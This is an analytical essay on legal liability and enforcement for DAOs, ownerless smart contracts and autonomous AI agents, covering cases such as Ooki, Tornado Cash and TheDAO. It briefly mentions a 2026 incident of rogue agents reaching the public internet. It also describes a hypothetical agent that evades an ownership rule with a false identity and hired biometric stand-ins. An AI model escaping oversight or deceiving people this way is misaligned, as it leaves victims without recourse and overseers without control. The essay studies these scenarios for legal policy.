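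The CFTC had defined the association as the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that this distinguished unfairly between token holders and would discourage them from taking part in governance. The definition would make holders liable even if they had voted only on harmless matters, and would exempt those who had never voted.

The other case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, began after a hacker tricked one of the developers into revealing private keys. Users who lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023, another federal court in California ruled that they had alleged enough to argue that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens were partners.

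*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned Lido, a service that pools people's Ethereum currency to earn rewards. A man who lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 the judge let the claim proceed against the DAO and three of the firms, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that those firms helped run the DAO. He dismissed the claim against the fourth firm. The bZx and Lido rulings both came before trial, and neither decided that a token holder owed money.

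These cases do more to answer De Filippi's question about who is responsible than her question about payment. The court in the Ooki case issued a judgment against the DAO, but a DAO that ignores a lawsuit may well not pay what the court orders. *Open Problems in DAOs* lists how to impose a judgment on a DAO or its members among the questions lawyers still need to answer.

The same approach fails when an agent has no members. A partnership needs at least two partners and an association at least two members, so a court cannot treat a program that acts alone as either. A Plantoid might still qualify as one of them, because its seed holders vote on commissions. If they also received dividends under its rules, they would look rather like business partners. A court would have much less basis for applying either category to an AI agent with its own wallet and no voters. People who buy a token the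 agent issued may profit from its success, but they are more like gamblers than partners if they have no say in what it does.

### When an AI agent's deployer is unknown or dead

Many AI agents that cause trouble have an obvious operator. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* discusses a 2026 incident in which rogue OpenAI agents reached the public internet. The models were on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could have shut them down, and a victim would have known whom to sue.

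*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two problems with agents that have no such operator. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a responsible person. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can identify one, but that person cannot change the running system. De Filippi would face an incapacitation gap if she learned about the terrorist charity and could not alter the contract. Hu and Rong argue that either gap defeats governance through rules addressed to people. Their claim is too strong where the aim is compensation, because a known deployer can pay damages while the agent is still running.

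An unknown deployer is a bigger obstacle. The victim could turn to the businesses that keep the agent running, but Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that each has a legitimate reason not to be held responsible for it.

| Layer | Who provides it | Why they might not be accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and networks | Telecommunications companies | They carry traffic regardless of its content, and much of it is encrypted |
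| Internet protocols | Internet service providers | They route data by its address without reading it |
| Blockchain | Validators, who check and record transactions | They process transactions without judging their purpose, and refusing some could cost them money |
| Decentralized computing market | Owners of the rented machines | They cannot see what runs inside a trusted execution environment |
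| Trusted execution environment | Chip manufacturers | They designed it so that even they cannot look inside remotely |
| Agent | Nobody | It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it |

Hu and Rong call this diffused accountability. They compare it with the "problem of many hands", Dennis Thompson's name for cases where many people contribute to an outcome but none meets the usual conditions for blame.

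The table has no row for the person who chose the model, wrote the agent's instructions and put the first money in its wallet. Hu and Rong consider this person, the deployer, elsewhere, but mainly to point out that punishing the deployer may not stop the agent. Their defence of the machine owners is also weaker than it looks. An owner cannot see inside a sealed environment, but did choose to rent out computing on those terms. Employers often have to pay for harm by employees they were not watching, and legislators could treat machine owners similarly, for instance by making them liable for an agent's harm unless they had recorded who ordered the work. Anonymous customers would then probably pay more or find fewer willing hosts.

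If the deployer is known but dead, the victim may have a claim against the estate. An English statute of 1934 allows this even when the damage occurs after the careless person's death. That would help someone who lost money a month after the deployer died. Decades later, the heirs would probably have spent the estate, and the agent might have changed greatly. Hu and Fangting describe how an agent drifts from its original purpose as new models replace old ones, its memory grows and it modifies itself. The more it drifts, the harder it becomes to attribute the harm to anything the deployer did.

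Hu and Fangting call these agents "feral", by analogy with animals such as wild pigs whose ancestors were domestic. The law holds owners liable for harm their animals do, which leaves nobody liable for harm done by feral ones. It tries to limit this problem by punishing people who abandon animals. A similar offence for software could cover anyone who deliberately releases an agent without leaving a person in charge, though it would also threaten De Filippi's dream project.

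The imaginary technical standard in their paper takes a milder approach, requiring every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not claim the agent after the owner's death, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons. Hu and Fangting then imagine an agent that evades the rule by buying a false identity, hiring people to pass the biometric checks and naming the invented human as its heir. The victim finds complete records but no one to sue, only a "defendant-shaped hole". The scheme is also weak because heirs can usually refuse an inheritance, and few people would accept an agent that owed more in damages than its wallet held.

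## Why might enforcement fail, and what could work instead?

A victim who has found someone to sue still has to get a remedy. Normally, the authorities identify a defendant, find a court with jurisdiction, stop the harmful act, and then seize assets or reverse a payment to return the victim's money. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) explain in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* why public blockchains obstruct this process.

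The same authors listed seven features in 2022, drawing on De Filippi and Wright's book. They did not pair each feature with an enforcement step, but most of the pairings below follow from their explanations.

| Feature | What it means | Step it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymity | People use the network through an address and need not give a name | Identifying a defendant |
| Transnational reach | Nodes and users are spread over many countries | Finding a jurisdiction |
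| Decentralization | Every node has a copy, and one surviving copy is enough to rebuild the network | Stopping the act by shutting down computers |
| Operational autonomy | A program keeps running after its creators leave | Stopping the act by giving orders to the creators |
| Lack of coercion | No operator can impose new rules on the users | Stopping the act by making an operator change the rules |
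| Trustlessness | People can pay each other without a bank or other intermediary | Seizing assets, since no bank can freeze them |
| Resistance to tampering | Nobody can edit or delete a recorded transaction | Reversing a payment |

Officials can still enforce the law in part. If they obtain a private key, they can take the coins it controls. They can also close the website most people use to reach a contract, but the contract keeps running and somebody else can build another website.

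Pseudonymity is probably the weakest of the seven obstacles because public blockchains are transparent. Once investigators connect a key to a person, they have a complete record of the key's transactions, which the person can hardly deny. The exceptions are the few blockchains that hide transaction details.

Courts can sometimes act before they know who the wrongdoer is. In a 2022 case, Singapore's High Court could not identify the suspected thieves, so it used freezing orders to stop cryptocurrency exchanges from releasing the stolen coins. Exchanges are businesses where people trade cryptocurrency, and many hold their customers' coins.

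### The rule of code

De Filippi and Wright introduced the phrase "rule of code" in 2018, and the 2024 article develops it by analogy with the rule of law. Under the rule of law, everyone is subject to the law, including the government, whereas under rule *by* law, a ruler uses the law to control others without being bound by it.

De Filippi and colleagues think a platform such as Facebook resembles the second case. The company writes the code, can change it whenever it likes and can delete a user's account. They call this rule by code. Governments can easily intervene, because they can order the company to change the platform.

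Under the rule of code, a system's technical rules bind everyone who uses it, and no operator can override them. If a computer on the Ethereum network tries to record a transaction that breaks the rules, the other computers reject the transaction, no matter who owns the first one. A government therefore has no operator to give orders to.

The rules are public and stable and apply equally to everyone, which satisfies some of the formal conditions that theorists set for the rule of law. The paper does not claim that this makes them just. A judge asked to enforce a contract would consider whether one side had committed fraud or lacked the legal capacity to agree, but a smart contract runs without any such check.

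The paper also concedes that in many DAOs, control rests with a few large token holders or a small group sharing the keys that can change the contracts. It replies that even these people must follow the change procedure written into the code in advance. This is true but doesn't help much. If the procedure lets a small group rewrite everything, that group is in practice above the code, and a court can give it orders. The rule of code therefore describes Bitcoin, or a contract that nobody can change, much better than it describes a typical DAO.

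### TheDAO attack

TheDAO raised $150 million in one month in 2016. An attacker then used a flaw in its smart contract to drain over $60 million.

People in the Ethereum community disagreed about whether this was theft, and nobody took the question to court. The attacker had defeated the investors' intentions but had done only what the code allowed, and some people thought the code was the whole agreement.

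De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers argued in 2022 that a judge who called the withdrawal from TheDAO theft could hardly have enforced an order to return the money. TheDAO was not registered anywhere and had no managers to receive the order. Most participants used pseudonyms. No company kept the accounts, so none could reverse the withdrawal, and no official could seize the coins. A court might still have ordered the attacker to pay compensation, but only if investigators had identified the attacker.

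Ethereum's community got the money back by changing the protocol, the rules that all the blockchain's nodes follow. Developers wrote a new version that moved the drained funds to a new contract, from which the investors could withdraw them. Nobody could force the nodes' operators to install this version, so its supporters first tried to find out whether enough people agreed. A large majority of the nodes then switched to it.

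A minority refused because they thought nobody should be able to undo a recorded transaction. They kept running the old version, which survives as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawal still stands. Programmers call such a split a fork.

De Filippi and colleagues conclude that people can override the rule of code if enough of them act together. But the circumstances of the 2016 attack on TheDAO were unusually favourable. The attacker's coins were in a contract with a waiting period of about four weeks, which gave the community time to respond. The loss was also large enough to threaten Ethereum's future, so people who had never invested in TheDAO had a reason to help.

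### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that makes payments hard to trace. Users deposit cryptocurrency from one address and withdraw it to another, and outsiders cannot easily connect the two. Some use it to keep their finances private, and others to launder money.

In August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. Americans could no longer legally deal with the listed contract addresses. De Filippi and colleagues report that the contracts kept working anyway. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project's files. The DAO connected with Tornado Cash shut down, the authorities arrested one developer, and American prosecutors later charged two founders. But users still deposited more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024.

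The paper concludes that the law can dissuade people from using a system even when it cannot stop the code, and its evidence supports this. By September 2022, at least 23 percent of new blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, complied with the sanctions. Some of the validators that produced them probably had no legal duty to comply. But the other validators could still process the payments, so users would have noticed little more than a delay unless most of the network refused. The $1.9 billion in deposits shows that many users were not deterred, but not how much more they would have deposited without the sanctions.

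A group of users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* and won on appeal in November 2024, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The law that Treasury relied on allows it to block property, and the court said property must be something a person can own, according to 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024). Nobody could change or remove these contracts, so not even their creators could own them.

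Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) adds that the appeals court looked for ownership, control and exclusivity, and found none of them. A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, which also deal with customers automatically, but the appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner.

The decision gives De Filippi's idea of an ownerless program a legal consequence she did not predict in 2014. On this reasoning, Treasury cannot block a Plantoid's contract as property if the contract is beyond anyone's control. Treasury could still sanction a terrorist charity that the Plantoid supported, and Americans who sent money to the charity would break the law.

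The decision has limits. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the court's reasoning would seem not to apply to them. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court did not decide whether Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an entity (an organization of people) instead of as property. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states.

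Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes Treasury's reason, the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. A month later, the trial court barred Treasury from enforcing the original sanctions.

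The technology kept the contracts running despite the sanctions, but it was only part of the reason the sanctions ended. The court was also interpreting a statute, which Congress could amend to cover programs that nobody owns. The contracts would presumably survive that too, but Americans would again risk penalties for using them.

### The people behind the code

Treasury found it much easier to keep sanctions on a person. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* records that Treasury removed the website and the smart contracts from the sanctions list but left Roman Semenov, one of the developers, on it.

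Criminal courts have also convicted two developers. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those charges.

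In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, a different mixing service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court accepted the forensic evidence linking him to it. The case shows that investigators can overcome pseudonymity, but it is less relevant to ownerless software because Bitcoin Fog had an operator.

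These cases seriously weaken any broad claim that blockchains escape the law. De Filippi and her co-authors do not make that claim, and write that the people involved in a network are not immune. But their examples emphasize what the authorities could not stop, and a government may care just as much about punishing those responsible and discouraging others. Enforcement against Tornado Cash did not stop the code, but it deterred some users and validators and led to the conviction of two developers.

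Punishing developers may discourage someone from launching a similar system, but it does nothing about the one already running. It also depends on finding a developer, which was easier with Tornado Cash because its founders had worked fairly openly.

### Regulation by code

De Filippi and colleagues divide the possible responses into two approaches. One, regulation by code, puts legal duties on the people and companies that can influence how a network operates. Governments brought much of the internet under control this way, by making service providers and large platforms police their users.

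| Target | What governments can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges, and companies that hold customers' keys | Make them check identities, refuse certain addresses or support one side of a fork | Users may hold their own keys and not need these companies |
| Miners and validators, who record transactions | License or ban them, as Iran did with Bitcoin miners | Those in other countries carry on |
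| Developers | Impose a duty to protect users | Developers can propose a change but cannot make the nodes install it |
| Users and token holders | Penalize them for dealing with a system or helping to govern it | Some had no say in what happened |

Many countries already regulate exchanges strictly. These rules affect even people who keep their own keys, because most eventually want ordinary money. An artist paid by a Plantoid, for example, will probably use an exchange to get money for rent. Governments have more businesses to regulate with AI agents than with a Plantoid, because most AI agents also depend on outside computing providers.

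Penalizing users is the crudest option. Soon after the sanctions on Tornado Cash, anonymous users sent small amounts from it to well-known Americans, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. The recipients could not refuse the money. The paper states that Americans who dealt with the contracts faced criminal liability whether or not they intended to break the law. This overstates the risk, because US sanctions law imposes civil penalties without proof of intent but reserves criminal ones for willful violations. Treasury also said in September 2022 that it would not prioritize cases like Fallon's. The objection to penalizing people for transfers they could not refuse still applies to those who unknowingly receive a DAO's governance tokens and could then share its debts.

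De Filippi and her coauthors argue that regulation by code works only where a network already depends on a few powerful businesses, and that it then makes those businesses more powerful. If exchanges decided which version of Ethereum survived, Ethereum would move from the rule of code towards rule by code. They also warn that strict rules may drive people abroad or out of governance altogether, leaving a government with less influence than before.

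The first drawback matters only to people who value decentralization. Someone who has lost savings to a fraud might be glad that a company is in charge. The second drawback is more awkward for governments, though a large country can probably tolerate it because exchanges don't want to lose its market.

### Regulation via governance

Regulation via governance means using legal pressure to influence the norms and collective decisions of the people who sustain a blockchain system. The idea builds on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that law, markets, social norms and technical design all regulate behaviour. A government cannot edit Ethereum's design, but it can try to influence the norms of the people who choose that design.

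Developers propose a change to the protocol, and the people who run nodes decide whether to install it. A blockchain that nobody else uses is worth very little, so each tries to choose the version they expect the others to choose. Game theorists call such an expected choice a Schelling point. Exchanges, wallet companies and respected individuals have unusually large influence over which version that is. If a law makes one version risky for them, they may support another, and the rest of the network may follow.

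The main example is an accident in 2017, when a flaw in wallet software from a company called Parity froze more than $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Some owners asked for another change to the protocol, as in 2016, but this time the community decided not to intervene.

Its members had several reasons. Some wanted to show that Ethereum's record was permanent. Others worried that helping might make them liable. Yoichi Hirai, who edited proposals for changes to Ethereum, resigned because he feared that a standard procedure for recovering lost funds might violate Japanese law. The community had procedures for technical upgrades but none for political decisions like this one, and its engineers mostly did not want responsibility for them.

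De Filippi and colleagues take this as proof that national law can influence a blockchain community without a court order. Here the influence worked against the people who had lost money, because fear of liability discouraged the only group that could have released the funds. No government seems to have wanted that result. The owners could have sued Parity for damages, but nobody did.

A legislature could try to reverse the incentive, for example by protecting developers who help carry out a court-approved recovery. The people running the nodes would still have to agree each time. Bitcoin's community would be harder to persuade than Ethereum's because it values an unchanging record more. Even a willing community could not debate every fraud. TheDAO's investors had a third of a huge fund at stake, whereas an artist cheated out of $1,000 would struggle to get anyone's attention.

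The two approaches also overlap. The authors include duties for developers, rules for exchanges and liability for validators among the ways to influence governance, but these also belong to regulation by code. The approaches differ mainly in what the government is trying to do. It can require an exchange to block certain payments, or it can give the exchange a reason to argue for a change that the whole network then adopts. The authors prefer the second because it leaves the decision with the community, but they don't specify which combinations of rules would achieve this, leaving that to future work.

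### Sandboxes and points of intervention

In 2022, the three authors had made the more concrete proposal that governments use regulatory sandboxes more widely. In a sandbox, a regulator exempts young companies from certain rules for a limited time and observes the results. Britain's financial regulator coined the term in 2015, and companies using blockchains have since tested products in sandboxes in Britain and Singapore.

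The paper proposes sandboxes to test the two kinds of equivalence in the COALA Model Law. Its example is a company that raises money by selling new tokens to the public. Securities law makes such a company publish expensive reports, mainly so that investors know what it is doing. If every transaction is on a public blockchain, investors may be able to check some of this directly. A regulator could exempt the company from some of the reporting in a sandbox and, if that worked, make the exemption permanent for anyone using the same design.

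Sandboxes suit companies that want to obey the law but find compliance too costly. De Filippi could perhaps have put a Plantoid through one before releasing it, and the regulator could have required a reserve to pay claims. But somebody has to apply, and nobody will apply for an agent whose deployer is unknown or dead. Sandboxes also don't help against a system like Tornado Cash once it is running.

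De Filippi has recently put more emphasis on the need for regulation. In a November 2025 interview during the launch of Indonesia's official blockchain, she said that technology without regulation is useless or even dangerous. She added that law gives democracy its structure and that, for new technologies, it needs "clear points of intervention". A year earlier, she and her co-authors had written in an article that the rule of law will not, and perhaps should not, always prevail over the rule of code. The two positions are compatible, since she and her co-authors also looked for places where governments can intervene, but the tone is noticeably different.

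She also said in the interview that today's DAOs are plutocracies, governed by the rich. This makes enforcement easier in one way, because a regulator can pressure a few large token holders more easily than thousands of small ones. But it weakens the case for regulation via governance inside a DAO. The authors want governments to respect a community's own decisions, and in a plutocracy those are largely the decisions of its richest members. An AI agent with no voters makes no collective decisions, so a government would have to work through the businesses that serve the agent or the community that maintains its blockchain.
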